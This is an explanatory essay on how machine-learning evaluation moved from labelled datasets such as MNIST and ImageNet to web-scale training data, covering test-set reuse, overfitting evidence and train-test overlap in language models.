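# From labelled datasets to web-scale training data: what changed for AI safety and evaluation

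## Training data, labels and test sets

Machine learning sets a computer program's behaviour using examples instead of rules written by a programmer. The program, called a model, contains many adjustable values called parameters. Training changes the parameters step by step until the model's outputs on one set of examples, the training set, are close to the desired ones. Researchers then run the trained model on separate examples, the test set, and count its errors. A benchmark combines a task, a test set and a scoring rule so that many groups can compare their models on equal terms.

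From the late 1980s to the late 2010s, most of the field worked with fixed datasets in which every example had a label, an answer attached by a person or a process, such as "dog" for a photograph. Since then, the strongest models have learned first from enormous amounts of web text and images that nobody labelled for a task. This changed both what models can do and what their test scores are evidence of. The second change matters for safety because developers and outside evaluators rely on tests to judge whether a model has dangerous abilities. A classifier of handwritten digits from 1998 and a language model from 2019 illustrate the two approaches.

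### A classifier of handwritten digits

MNIST is a collection of handwritten digits that LeCun, Bottou and colleagues (1998) used to compare character recognition methods in *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition*. Each example is a 28-by-28-pixel greyscale image with a label from 0 to 9. *The MNIST Database*, the download page by LeCun, Cortes and Burges, provides the images and labels in separate files. The compressed training images take up 9.9 megabytes and their labels less than 29 kilobytes, but the labels define the task a model learns.

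LeCun and colleagues' best-known model, LeNet-5, is a neural network (layers of simple arithmetic units that feed into one another) with about 60,000 parameters. It takes the pixels of a picture as input and outputs ten numbers, one for each digit. A formula called the loss function measures how far this output is from the correct output for the picture's label. For each picture, the training procedure calculates how a small change to each parameter would affect the loss, then adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers it. LeNet-5 went through the 60,000 training pictures twenty times.

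The researchers froze the parameters and tested the network on 10,000 more pictures, written by different people. It got 0.95% of them wrong. Its error rate on the training pictures had fallen to 0.35%.

### Overfitting, generalisation and the reach of a score

A gap of this kind is normal, because a model can reduce its training error either by learning patterns that hold for handwritten digits in general or by fitting accidental features of the training pictures. A program that stored all 60,000 pictures with their labels would make almost no training errors but would be useless on new digits. Generalisation is a model's success on examples outside its training set. Overfitting is fitting the training examples in ways that do not carry over to new ones.

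LeCun and colleagues describe the usual symptom: as training goes on, the training error keeps falling while the test error reaches a minimum and then climbs. They did not observe it in LeNet-5, possibly because they kept the parameter changes fairly large throughout. They also give an approximate rule for the gap between the two error rates:

test error − training error ≈ k(h/P)^α

Here P is the number of training examples, h measures the model's capacity (roughly, how complicated a pattern it can fit), k is a constant, and α lies between 0.5 and 1. If α is 0.5, four times as much data halves the gap. A model with more capacity fits its training set better but widens the gap, so bigger models needed bigger datasets well before anyone trained on the web. To get more data with little extra work, the team shifted, squeezed and slanted the original pictures at random, which gave them 540,000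 extra examples. A squeezed 4 is still a 4, so each new picture could keep the label of its original. With the extra examples, the test error dropped to 0.8%.

The reason for trusting a test score at all is statistical. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2026), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, set it out in terms of two quantities. The empirical error is the average error over the n examples in the test set:

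R̂(f) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

In this formula, f is the model, xᵢ is a test example, yᵢ is its label, and ℓ is the scoring rule, which for digits is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The expected error R(f) is the same average taken over the whole population from which the test examples came. Nobody can observe R(f) directly, but the average test error is a sound estimate of it if three conditions hold: the test data are independent of the model (for instance, nobody trained on them), the examples are independent draws from one fixed distribution, and there are enough of them. Weaker versions of these conditions are enough for some purposes. The third condition is the easiest to quantify. For an error rate near 1% on 10,000 pictures, *Cold Case* (Yadav and Bottou, 2019) gives a margin of about 0.2 percentage points either way at 95% confidence.

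The estimate applies to the population that supplied the test examples, and the history of MNIST shows how narrow that population can be. The digits came from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which had proposed one set for training and another for testing. Census Bureau employees had written the training set and high-school students the test set, and the employees' digits were much cleaner. A score under NIST's split would have reflected the difference between the two groups of writers as well as the quality of the learning method. LeCun and colleagues therefore pooled the sources and put half of the students in the training set and the other half in the test set. The new score clearly measured how well a method read digits, but only those written by this mix of American Census employees and high-school students.

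The source of a test set includes the software that prepared it, and that software can affect scores by introducing differences smaller than those in handwriting. Yadav and Bottou reconstructed the lost procedure that had turned NIST's scans into MNIST and found that a rounding error had left the digits about half a pixel off centre. Models they trained on correctly centred digits did substantially worse on the official MNIST test set.

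The reconstruction also recovered 50,000 test digits that MNIST's creators had prepared in 1994 but never distributed. A version of LeNet-5 got 0.82% of the official test digits wrong and 1.08% of the recovered ones. With margins of error of 0.2 and 0.1 points, the two ranges just overlap, so chance could explain the difference for this one model. But the other methods that Yadav and Bottou tried also tended to do slightly worse on the recovered digits. One would expect this after researchers had spent 25 years choosing methods partly by their results on the official test. That practice weakens the independence that the first condition requires, though the damage looks small.

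Any broader claim needs its own argument. Freiesleben and Zezulka treat the move from a good score on one image benchmark to "progress in image classification" as a separate inference, with assumptions that the test score alone cannot justify.

### A language model

GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, was trained on stretches of text. Software first splits the text into tokens, the units that the model reads and predicts, which are usually words or parts of words. The target at each position is the token that comes next. Given "The capital of France is", the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the actual next token. If that token is "Paris", a probability of one half gives a loss of about 0.7, and a probability of one in a hundred gives a loss of about 4.6. Training then makes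 small changes to the parameters to lower the loss, much as for LeNet-5. A passage of a thousand tokens yields about a thousand targets without any human labelling.

One could test such a model the way LeCun and colleagues tested theirs, by holding back some of the text and measuring the loss on it, but people who use language models mostly care about something other than this loss. In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019) gave GPT-2 documents and questions from CoQA, a benchmark of conversational question answering. GPT-2 scored 55 out of 100 for overlap with the reference answers. It matched or beat three of the four comparison systems without using CoQA's training set of more than 127,000 examples.

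CoQA, like MNIST, came with training examples for the same task as its test set, but these were not used to train GPT-2. The model learned from web pages and was then tested on a task it had never been explicitly trained to do.

Developers now train models in stages. In pretraining, the first and by far the largest stage, the model learns from broad data, mostly by predicting tokens. This produces a base model, which continues text but does not reliably follow instructions. Post-training covers the later stages that shape the model for use. It relies on much smaller datasets, including answers people have written, judgements about which of two answers is better, and problems whose solutions a program can check. The term "pre-training" is older than this division into stages. Hardt and Recht (2021), in *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions*, use it for training an image classifier on a large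 labelled dataset and then reusing what it has learned for another classification problem, a process that uses labels throughout.

### Who chooses the training data

The largest change for evaluation is in who chooses the training and test data. *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (Zhang, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) observes that whoever designed an evaluation previously would generally specify both the training set and the test set. Today a model's developer chooses the training data and often keeps it private, while somebody else writes the test and often publishes it.

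The statistical argument does not strictly require one party to choose both the training data and the test set. Freiesleben and Zezulka's three conditions do not require a model to have trained on data resembling the test, so GPT-2's score on CoQA is a legitimate measurement if the conditions hold. But outsiders can no longer check the first condition, independence. With MNIST, they could check it against a published list of which pictures belonged to which set. With a private web-scale corpus, they must rely on the developer's word, if the developer has given it. Zhang and colleagues found adequate public information for only 9 of 30 models.

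Scores can be hard to compare even when no test questions have leaked. Moritz Hardt points out in *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, that evaluators neither know nor control how much material similar to the test is in a model's training data. Two models with the same score may have been trained on very different amounts of it. When everyone trained on the same 60,000 digits, differences in scores came from the method, apart from chance and any changes a team made to the shared data. Now they can also come from the training data, and readers usually cannot tell from the scores which caused the difference.

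The second condition has also become harder to interpret. MNIST's test digits were a sample from a population that researchers could describe. MMLU, one of the most cited tests of language models, consists of 14,042 college-level multiple-choice questions, and it is not obvious what population they represent. An MMLU score measures performance on those questions. How far it also measures "knowledge" or "reasoning" depends on further assumptions of the kind that Freiesleben and Zezulka want researchers to state.

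Older labelled datasets were not always well documented. MNIST's download page describes the first 5,000 test digits as the cleaner half, taken from NIST's original training set. Yadav and Bottou matched the digits to their writers and found the reverse. High-school students wrote the first 5,001, and 48 Census employees wrote the rest. But because the data were public, they could find the mistake 25 years later without anyone's permission.

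### How large the datasets are

The table compares two labelled image collections with three text collections. Researchers used the 1,000-category version of ImageNet, with labels checked by paid online workers, for an annual image-recognition contest. GPT-3, which Brown and colleagues described in 2020, was OpenAI's successor to GPT-2. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, released the Dolma 3 corpus in 2025 with the Olmo 3 models. Dolma 3 is included as an example of a collection that outsiders can inspect, since the leading companies seldom publish comparable details.

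| Dataset | Date | Size | What the figure counts | Source of the training target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1998 | 60,000 (plus 10,000 for testing) | images | digit label |
| ImageNet, 1,000 categories | 2012 | about 1.28 million | training images | category label |
| WebText, for GPT-2 | 2019 | about 40 GB | stored text | next token |
| GPT-3's training data | 2020 | about 300 billion | tokens processed in training | next token |
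| Dolma 3 | 2025 | about 9.3 trillion | tokens in the collection | next token |

Dataset sizes given in images, gigabytes and tokens are hard to compare. An image and a token are different kinds of thing, so it makes little sense to say how many times larger a text corpus is than ImageNet. Gigabytes convert to tokens only roughly. At four characters per token, a common rule of thumb for English, WebText would contain about ten billion tokens. Even token counts may measure different things, such as the text collected or the text used in training. GPT-3's sources held around 500 billion tokens, but training used 300 billion. It went through Wikipedia about three times and used less than half of the crawled web pages. The figure for Dolma 3 is the amount the institute collected, and a given model may train on only part of it.

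### What "unlabelled" means

A web corpus is called unlabelled because nobody went through it attaching answers for the model to learn. Training still compares each output with a target, but the target comes from the text itself. Hardt and Recht describe this as a way of getting labels from unlabelled data, and note that several of the methods that work best without annotators turn the problem back into ordinary pattern recognition. On that view, training has changed less since 1998 than the word "unlabelled" suggests. The difference is that a web corpus can be built without paying annotators, so their wages no longer limit its size.

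People can still select data that nobody labels. According to OpenWebText2's *WebText Background*, OpenAI built WebText from links posted on the discussion site Reddit up to December 2017, keeping those whose posts had a score of 3 or higher. It left out Wikipedia and removed duplicates and non-English pages. Reddit's users never labelled an example, but by voting on what they found interesting, useful or funny, they had a good deal of influence over GPT-2's training set.

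Web text also contains plenty of answers. A forum question followed by a reply, or a sentence next to its translation, has much the same form as a labelled example, although its author wrote it for other people to read. This plausibly helps explain why GPT-2 could attempt CoQA at all. Developers use purpose-made labels again in post-training, and tests have always needed them, because somebody has to decide which option is correct for each of MMLU's 14,042 questions.

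## How labelled benchmarks steered research, and why they worked

For several years Yann LeCun kept a list on his website of the lowest error rates different methods had reached on MNIST. Public leaderboards like this gave researchers a shared target, and by the 2010s competing on them was the main way to prove a new method. Statistical theory gave little reason to expect this to work, because everyone kept reusing the same test examples. It worked better than the theory suggested, though mainly the ranking of the models carried over to new data, and their scores changed a great deal.

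### The common task method

The arrangement grew out of funders' doubts about artificial intelligence. DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, paid for much of the early work, but researchers repeatedly promised results within a few years and didn't deliver them. By the mid-1980s many agencies hesitated to fund the field at all. Charles Wayne, a DARPA programme manager, thought stricter evaluation could overcome this reluctance, according to *Datasets*, a chapter of an online textbook on fairness and machine learning. He had NIST, the institute that later supplied MNIST's digits, prepare shared speech recordings, and he judged his speech recognition programme by how well systems did on them.

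The common task method replaces a broad ambition, such as understanding speech, with a benchmark on one narrow problem. The organiser publishes the training examples and withholds the test examples. A funder can then see whether scores are rising without relying on researchers' accounts of their own work. Kenneth Ward Church, a researcher in the field, called the resulting project "glamour-and-deceit-proof". He also noted that researchers who had objected to official tests twice a year began to test themselves every hour, which let them improve their systems in many small steps. The method's main ideas are older, and Freiesleben and Zezulka trace them to the 1959 doctoral thesis of Bill Highleyman, who mailed his dataset of handwritten characters to other researchers.

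One early product was TIMIT, named after Texas Instruments and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. A prototype came out on CD-ROM in December 1988. TIMIT contains about five hours of speech from 630 people reading ten sentences each, with fixed training and test sets. According to its thorough documentation, most of the speakers worked for Texas Instruments, 70% were men, and 578 of the 630 were white. A good score on TIMIT was therefore weak evidence that a speech recogniser would work well for other speakers, and early recognisers did show large demographic and racial biases.

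A looser version of the practice spread through the rest of machine learning. In 1987 David Aha, a doctoral student at the University of California, Irvine, put a collection of datasets online for anyone to download. It became the UCI Machine Learning Repository. Most of its datasets are small, and the most popular one contains measurements of 150 iris flowers. But researchers could now compare results on the same problems, and those who used a well-known dataset were less likely to be suspected of picking data to suit their method.

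### ImageNet and AlexNet

By the late 2000s, models tended to overfit the available image datasets and did poorly on real photographs. The Stanford team behind ImageNet mainly wanted scale, according to Communications of the ACM's *Competition Makes Big Datasets the Winners*. The team took its categories from WordNet, a database of English that groups synonyms and arranges the groups in a hierarchy, with "husky" under "working dog" and "working dog" under "dog". It then searched for each category's nouns on image search engines and the photo-sharing site Flickr, which returned a large number of candidate pictures, many of them irrelevant.

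Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online market for small paid tasks, then decided whether each candidate picture belonged to its category. At least ten workers judged each picture, and the team discarded pictures on which the workers disagreed. About 49,000 workers from 167 countries took part over several years. For each picture, they answered a yes-or-no question about one category, so the label did not record what else was in the picture.

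ImageNet launched in 2009 with more than three million pictures and later grew to almost 15 million. Its annual contest, which ran from 2010 to 2017, used 1,000 of the dataset's categories. This odd selection included 118 breeds of dog, many of which the organisers had added to make the contest harder, but only three kinds of people: groom, baseball player and scuba diver.

Entrants could make five guesses per picture and were marked correct if one of them matched the label. In 2012 AlexNet, from Geoffrey Hinton's group at the University of Toronto, beat the competition by about 11 percentage points. Like LeNet-5, AlexNet is a convolutional neural network, so its early layers apply the same small filters across the whole picture. Because entrants shared the same data, as with MNIST, such a margin was hard to attribute to anything but the method. Neural networks soon dominated the contest,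 and the reported error rate fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 3.57% in 2015.

### The search for architectures

Much of the later competition was over architecture, the design of a network's layers and the connections between them. Testing a design on ImageNet took a lot of computation, so many researchers started with CIFAR-10 and scaled up the designs that did best. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 tiny pictures in ten classes, such as frogs, ships and trucks. ImageNet has about 24 times as many training pictures and roughly 100 times as many pixels in each, so one pass through it involves some 2,400 times as many pixels. In his essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Hardt repeats the folklore that some of the best ImageNet architectures began on CIFAR-10, and he cites a count of more than 15,000 papers that used it.

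Barret Zoph and Quoc Le, at Google, later automated this trial and error, an approach called neural architecture search. One network proposed designs. The system trained each design on CIFAR-10 and used its accuracy on held-out pictures as a reward to improve the first network. A follow-up used CIFAR-10 to search for a small building block, then stacked copies of it into a bigger network for ImageNet, called NASNet. A program can try far more designs than a person can, so it matters more how often researchers can safely reuse the same set of pictures.

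### Why a reused test set should wear out

Textbooks had warned for decades against reusing test sets. In 1973 Duda and Hart described refining a classifier over many rounds of testing as a form of "training on the testing data". The usual advice is to use the test set only once, at the end. In practice, researchers run tens of thousands of evaluations on a popular test set.

Some arithmetic shows when reuse does harm. ImageNet has 50,000 public evaluation pictures (strictly its validation set, which most papers used as a test set). Suppose 1,000 models take this test, and that all of them existed before anyone saw a score. For a single model, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that the test error R̂ differs from the expected error R by more than ε, where n is the number of test pictures:

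P(|R̂ − R| > ε) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²)

The chance that at least one of k models is off by that much is at most k times larger. Setting 2k·e^(−2nε²) equal to 0.05 and solving for ε gives

ε = √(ln(2k/0.05) / 2n) ≈ 0.010

So with 95% confidence, all 1,000 scores are within about one percentage point of their true values. The same formula gives 0.6 points for one model and 1.3 points for a million. Testing many models adds little error by itself, because k, the number of models, appears only inside a logarithm.

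This calculation no longer holds when people use earlier scores to build the next model. Google Research's *The reusable holdout* (2015) calls this adaptivity and gives machine learning competitions as a perfect example, because entrants can submit a model, see its score on the held-out data, and submit another. An extreme case is a test with 50,000 questions, each with two possible answers, where coin flips decided which were correct. No model can really do better than 50%. Someone submits 1,000 sets of random guesses, and luck puts each set roughly 0.2 points above or below 50%. They then reverse every answer in the sets that scored below 50% and take the majority answer across all the sets for each question. The tiny advantages add up, so the combined answers score about 54.5% on the test, although they would score 50% on new questions.

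*The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (Feldman, Frostig and Hardt, 2019) states that, for two-class problems, the worst-case bias from testing k models on the same n examples is of order √(k/n). With 1,000 models and 50,000 pictures, √(k/n) is about 0.14, or 14 percentage points before allowing for a constant factor, which is more than AlexNet's winning margin.

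But ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so a random guess is much less likely to be right than with two. For m classes, Feldman and colleagues show that the worst-case bias is at most of the order of the larger of √(k·log(n)/(mn)) and k/n, ignoring further logarithmic factors. Here k/n is larger, at 2 percentage points. This is much less than the two-class formula suggests, but still more than the gap between many leading models. How much bias researchers had introduced in practice had to be measured.

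### A new test set for ImageNet

The direct way to find out is to test old models on new pictures. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) did this for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, following the original procedures as closely as they could. For ImageNet, they took pictures uploaded to Flickr in a similar period and gave Mechanical Turk workers much the same task as before. They mixed in pictures from the original set to measure how often workers accepted them, then picked 10,000 new pictures with similar acceptance rates.

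Every model did worse on the new pictures, by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by about 11 to 14 on ImageNet. The best ImageNet model's accuracy fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, and AlexNet's fell from 56.5% to 44.0%. When models were allowed five guesses per picture, the best model's accuracy fell from 96% to 90%, a drop equal to about five years of progress. With 10,000 pictures, chance accounts for about one point of difference at most.

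That left two main explanations. Either years of reuse had fitted the models to the old pictures, or the new pictures were harder. If reuse were to blame, one would expect the later models to lose the most, since their designers had seen the most earlier scores. In fact they lost slightly less. On ImageNet, the two accuracies follow a straight line:

new accuracy ≈ 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2 points

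A one-point gain on the old test images went with a gain of about 1.1 points on the new ones, and for CIFAR-10 the corresponding gain was 1.7 points. The ranking of the models hardly changed. NASNet, which was designed by automated search, moved up from fourth place to first, so at least in this case the search had not simply exploited the old test.

Recht and colleagues concluded that the pictures were the more likely cause. To see how much the choice of pictures mattered, they built two more test sets from the same Flickr candidates, using different rules for how many workers had to accept a picture.

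| Rule for choosing new pictures | Average share of workers accepting a picture | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Match the acceptance rates of the originals | 73% | −11.8 points |
| Accepted by at least 70% of workers | 85% | −3.2 points |
| The ten most accepted in each category | 93% | +2.1 points |

All three sets contain correctly labelled pictures, yet average accuracy varies by 14 points. That is about as large as the gap between the worst and best of the tested convolutional networks that improved on AlexNet. A claim such as "this model recognises 83% of images" therefore depends heavily on a detail of how the images were collected, which few readers would think to ask about.

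It is still not clear why the matched set was so much harder for models than the original, whose pictures had an average acceptance rate of 71%. One possible reason is that about ten workers' judgments give only a rough estimate of how recognisable a picture is, so matching on these estimates could let in pictures that are harder than they appear. The new pictures may not be harder for people. In a small check on CIFAR-10, the researchers took the pictures that were hardest for models from both the original and the new test set, and human accuracy was about the same on the two groups. The experiment also does not rule out that reusing the original test set raised all the old scores by the same amount, since that would not have made later models lose more than earlier ones.

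Still, studies of other benchmarks have also found little or no overfitting from reuse. Miller (2022), in *Validity Challenges in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, rebuilt the test set of SQuAD, a popular set of questions about Wikipedia articles, and found no sign of overfitting after more than five years of heavy use. He cites a similar finding for contests on the platform Kaggle. Yadav and Bottou had used recovered MNIST digits to show only slight overfitting after 25 years.

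One of several mechanisms that might have protected these tests is selective publication. Avrim Blum and Hardt devised a leaderboard algorithm, the Ladder, that shows a new score only if it beats the previous best by a set margin. Otherwise it shows the old record again. With a margin of one percentage point, it can show at most about 100 improvements however many models people submit, so competitors learn little about the test set that they could exploit. Journals and conferences may have a similar effect when they reward only improvements on the record. This cannot be the whole explanation for ImageNet, since anyone could privately test models on its public images as often as they liked.

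Miller offers another reason, which is that models on these benchmarks make very similar predictions. He proves that this similarity gives some protection against overfitting. Testing a thousand similar models amounts to testing far fewer than a thousand separate ideas, whereas the coin-flip attack needs unrelated guesses. Recht and colleagues could not say which of these mechanisms mattered most, and nobody seems to have settled it since.

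### ImageNot

Recht and colleagues tested trained models on pictures meant to resemble the originals, so the architectures might still have suited ImageNet in particular, and a different benchmark might have favoured others. To test this, Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) built *ImageNot*, a dataset as unlike ImageNet as they could make it while keeping its size, with 1,000 classes and 1,000 pictures in each.

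They left out any class close to one in ImageNet. The pictures came from LAION-5B, a public collection of more than five billion captioned web images. Software compared each picture's caption with the dictionary definition of a class and kept the closest matches. No person checked the labels, so they are much noisier than ImageNet's. A network they trained to tell which of the two datasets a picture came from was right 97% of the time, which shows that the datasets are different.

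Salaudeen and Hardt then trained nine well-known architectures, from AlexNet to designs of the 2020s, from scratch on ImageNot. They already knew how the models ranked on ImageNet and could have tuned each one until the ranking matched, so they set the same tuning budget for every model in advance. Accuracy was about 40% to 60%, compared with 57% to 85% on ImageNet, but the models ranked in the same order. Their relative improvements matched too. When Salaudeen and Hardt divided each model's accuracy by AlexNet's, the results on the two datasets had a correlation of 0.99.

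This is good evidence that architectural progress on ImageNet did not depend on its particular categories or on careful labelling. But all nine designs had already succeeded on ImageNet, and they span a decade of large gains. The experiment shows that these designs would also have led to progress on ImageNot, but it does not show how well designs that researchers abandoned because of poor ImageNet scores would have performed there.

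### When the labels become the limit

Noisy labels matter less for ranking models whose scores are far apart than for separating top models whose scores are close. In a sample of 80 categories from the full ImageNet database, an average of 99.7% of the pictures belonged to their labelled category. But Shankar and colleagues, whom Freiesleben and Zezulka cite, estimate that about a fifth of ImageNet pictures have more than one plausible label. A model that answers "desk" for a picture of a laptop on a desk may be marked wrong because the workers who labelled the picture were asked only about laptops.

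*Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) tested how much this mattered by collecting new labels for the evaluation pictures, with several per picture where appropriate, and scoring both the models and the original labels against them. Several models did better than the original labels. Among the less accurate half of the models, each extra point on the original labels went with 0.86 points on the new ones. The relationship was weaker among the best models, whose higher scores on the original labels could partly reflect skill at reproducing the annotators' choices.

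### The critics and Hardt's defence

Critics had questioned what these datasets represent well before this. In 2011 Antonio Torralba and Alexei Efros compared several popular image collections by training models on one and testing them on others, and the models did worse on the others. Salaudeen and Hardt list the biases Torralba and Efros found, which were selection bias (which pictures get in), capture bias (how photographers tend to frame things), and negative set bias (what represents "everything else" when a model learns to recognise an object).

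ImageNet was much larger but still had selection bias. In *What Makes ImageNet Look Unlike LAION*, Shirali and Hardt attribute part of this bias to people choosing ImageNet's pictures by looking at them, which favours stereotypical examples of a category. When they rebuilt the dataset by searching captions alone, models trained on ImageNet did significantly worse on the new version. Models also rely on backgrounds and other objects that often appear with the target. On ObjectNet, a test set of objects in varied positions, viewpoints and surroundings, standard ImageNet models lost 40 to 45 points of accuracy.

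Hardt accepts these criticisms and others, including the treatment of annotators and the advantage that benchmarks give to large companies. He claims only that researchers could reliably use benchmarks to tell which of two methods was better, even though the scores themselves did not carry over to other data. Miller's results support this claim. He tested more than 100,000 models under about 60 changes of data and in most cases found a close linear relationship between accuracy on the old data and accuracy on the new. However, much of this evidence comes from a small group of connected researchers. Hardt co-wrote the ImageNot and Ladder papers, and he and Recht supervised Miller's thesis.

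A reliable ranking may be enough for a researcher choosing an architecture, but not for someone deciding whether a system is safe to use, because even the best model available may fail too often. Miller mentions systems for detecting pneumonia or sepsis that were trained on one hospital's data and failed dramatically when used in another.

A benchmark can also rank methods reliably while the field works on the wrong problem. According to Communications of the ACM, Bernard Koch, Emily Denton and colleagues analysed five years of papers and found that eight datasets, including ImageNet, each appeared in more than 500 papers, while most datasets appeared in fewer than ten. Koch and David Peterson have since called this an epistemic monoculture, a field in which one approach crowds out the others. Competing on benchmarks lets researchers quickly recognise a better method, but it gives them little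 reason to keep working on one that currently scores badly.

Neural networks had lost out this way before. In the 1990s, support vector machines, a different kind of classifier, were competitive with them on handwritten digits, and *Datasets* gives this as one reason interest in neural networks declined. The advantage of neural networks became clear only on larger and harder benchmarks such as ImageNet. The digit rankings were accurate for digits but a poor guide to which method had more room to improve. This seems to me the most serious objection to Hardt's defence, because evidence that rankings carry over between existing datasets does not address it.

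Hardt does not extend the defence to language models. In his essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, he warns that their rankings are less stable than rankings were in the ImageNet era.

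## How models came to learn without labels

By 2001 the web already held hundreds of billions of words, far too many to label by hand as ImageNet's workers later did with pictures. In self-supervised learning, software instead hides part of each example and the model predicts it from the rest. GPT-2's next-token prediction is one form of this. Researchers had long known the idea, but it took a series of results between 2001 and 2022 to move most of the field's effort to it.

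### Predicting the next token

GPT-2's loss, averaged over a text of T tokens, x₁ to x_T, is

L = −(1/T) Σ ln p(x_t | x₁, …, x_{t−1})

where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. This is the cross-entropy loss, and its unit is the nat, after the natural logarithm.

In the sentence "She poured the tea into a cup", with each word treated as one token, many words could follow "She poured the", so a model might give "tea" a probability of only 0.05, for a loss of 3.0 nats. It might then give "into" a probability of 0.5 (0.69 nats), "a" 0.25 (1.39 nats) and "cup" 0.5 (0.69 nats). The average loss over these four words is 1.44 nats. Raising e to that power gives the perplexity, about 4.2, which means that the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 4.2 equally likely words.

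No amount of training text will eliminate this loss entirely, because the opening words don't determine whether this particular woman poured tea or wine. At best, a model can learn how often each word follows such a beginning.

### More data against better algorithms

Banko and Brill (2001), in *Scaling to Very Very Large Corpora for Natural Language Disambiguation*, showed early on how useful training targets could be when nobody had to label them by hand. They worked at Microsoft and wanted a better grammar checker. Before designing new algorithms, they tried giving existing ones much more text. The task was to choose between words that people confuse, such as "then" and "than". Software replaced each of these words with a marker, and a program had to restore the right one. Any well-edited text already contains the right words, so these served as the labels.

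Researchers at the time usually compared methods trained on a million words or less. Banko and Brill collected a billion, from news, scientific abstracts, literature and other sources. They trained four simple methods on larger and larger portions of this text and tested them on a separate million words from the Wall Street Journal. Average accuracy over ten sets of confusable words rose by a roughly constant amount with each tenfold increase in training text, up to a billion words. None of the methods was near its limit at a million words, so comparisons at that size were a doubtful guide to which method would do best with more data.

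Banko and Brill also tried training with fewer correct answers. They trained ten classifiers on a million words, let them label the rest of the text, and kept only the cases on which all ten agreed. Accuracy at choosing between "among" and "between" rose from 81.8% to 83.4% after the classifiers had labelled ten million words, but fell back to 82.5% at 500 million. Training on the true answers for the full billion words gave 90.2%. Banko and Brill thought the agreed cases were probably a biased sample, and that the bias eventually outweighed the benefit of more data. Next-token prediction does not have this particular problem, because the target is always what the writer wrote. Banko and Brill still urged the field to build larger annotated collections.

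Eight years later, *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data* (Halevy, Norvig and Pereira, 2009) went further, arguing from experience rather than a new experiment. The three Google researchers had learned from speech recognition and machine translation that simple models with a lot of data tend to beat elaborate models with less, and that memorising examples works well when there are enough of them. The paper recommended methods that learn from unlabelled data, because there is so much more of it than labelled data.

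### From word vectors to pretrained models

One of the first widely used products of this approach was Google's word2vec, which represents each word as a list of numbers, called a vector. One version predicts a word from the words around it, and the other predicts the surrounding words from the word (*A Survey of Neural Network Techniques for Feature Extraction from Text*, 2017). Words that appear in similar contexts end up with similar vectors, even though nobody has labelled their meanings. Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues learned good vectors from 1.6 billion words in less than a day (*Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space*, 2013).

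Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues' follow-up the same year, *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality* (2013), reduced the computation needed for training with a method called negative sampling. The program learns to tell a word's real neighbours from a few words drawn at random, instead of calculating a probability for every word in the vocabulary. The team acknowledged that such vectors ignore word order and represent idiomatic phrases poorly. For instance, the meanings of "Canada" and "Air" do not easily combine into "Air Canada". Word2vec also gives "bank" the same vector whether the sentence is about rivers or money.

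Four systems from 2018 learned to represent words in context. ELMo ran one language model forwards through a sentence and another backwards, and passed their internal values to a separate program for the task. ULMFiT kept the whole language model. Its developers pretrained it on general text, trained it further on text from the task's subject area, and finally fine-tuned it by training it on labelled examples to classify documents. OpenAI's GPT, the predecessor of GPT-2, used a similar recipe with a transformer, a neural network architecture Google researchers had introduced the year before. Google's BERT, also a transformer, learned to predict hidden words in a passage from the words on both sides.

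Developers could now use one expensive pretraining run for many tasks, and each task needed fewer labelled examples because the model had already learned a lot about language. But they still had to collect some labels for every task, and with the last three systems they usually had to train a separate copy of the model for each one.

### Giving the task as text

There were already signs that a language model might manage without the labelled examples. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) credits a 2018 project with the first such observation. A model trained to generate Wikipedia articles had also learned to transliterate names between languages, which its developers described as an unexpected side effect. The original GPT paper tested four ways of getting the model to attempt tasks before any fine-tuning, and performance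 improved steadily as pretraining went on. This led OpenAI to use GPT-2 to study what a model can do without task-specific training, such as answering CoQA's questions.

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) describes GPT-3, a network of 175 billion parameters, ten times as many as any earlier model of its kind. A user might write three English words, each with its French translation, and then a fourth English word. The most likely continuation is the French translation of the fourth word, so a model that predicts text well will translate it. The examples appear only in the prompt, and the model's parameters do not change. Given a few such examples, GPT-3 was sometimes competitive with the best fine-tuned systems.

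OpenAI found that GPT-3 still struggled on some datasets, and that its scores on others were hard to trust because it had been trained on web data.

### Noisy labels for images

Image researchers first tried using many more labels of lower quality. Google had an internal collection, JFT-300M, with 300 million images and 375 million labels in 18,291 categories. About 20% of the labels were wrong, according to *On The State of Data In Computer Vision* (2021). *Revisiting Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data in Deep Learning Era* (2017) tested whether the extra images made up for the errors. The researchers pretrained one network on JFT-300M and another on ImageNet, then fine-tuned both to find objects in photographs. The JFT-300M network scored 3.3 points higher on COCO, a standard test of object detection. Pretraining on ImageNet and then on JFT-300M raised the gain to 4.4 points. The researchers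 noted that doubling the number of layers in a leading network had recently brought a smaller improvement.

Facebook trained networks to predict the hashtags on Instagram images. Many hashtags describe what is in the picture, because people add them to help others find it. But *Revisiting Weakly Supervised Pre-Training of Visual Perception Models* (2022) points out that a tag such as #repost gives a model no information about the image, and that users leave out tags for most of what a picture shows. Even so, *Exploring the Limits of Weakly Supervised Pretraining* (2018) reports that a network trained to predict 1,500 hashtags on nearly a billion images reached 84.2% on ImageNet after fine-tuning, 4.6 points above the same architecture without the Instagram images.

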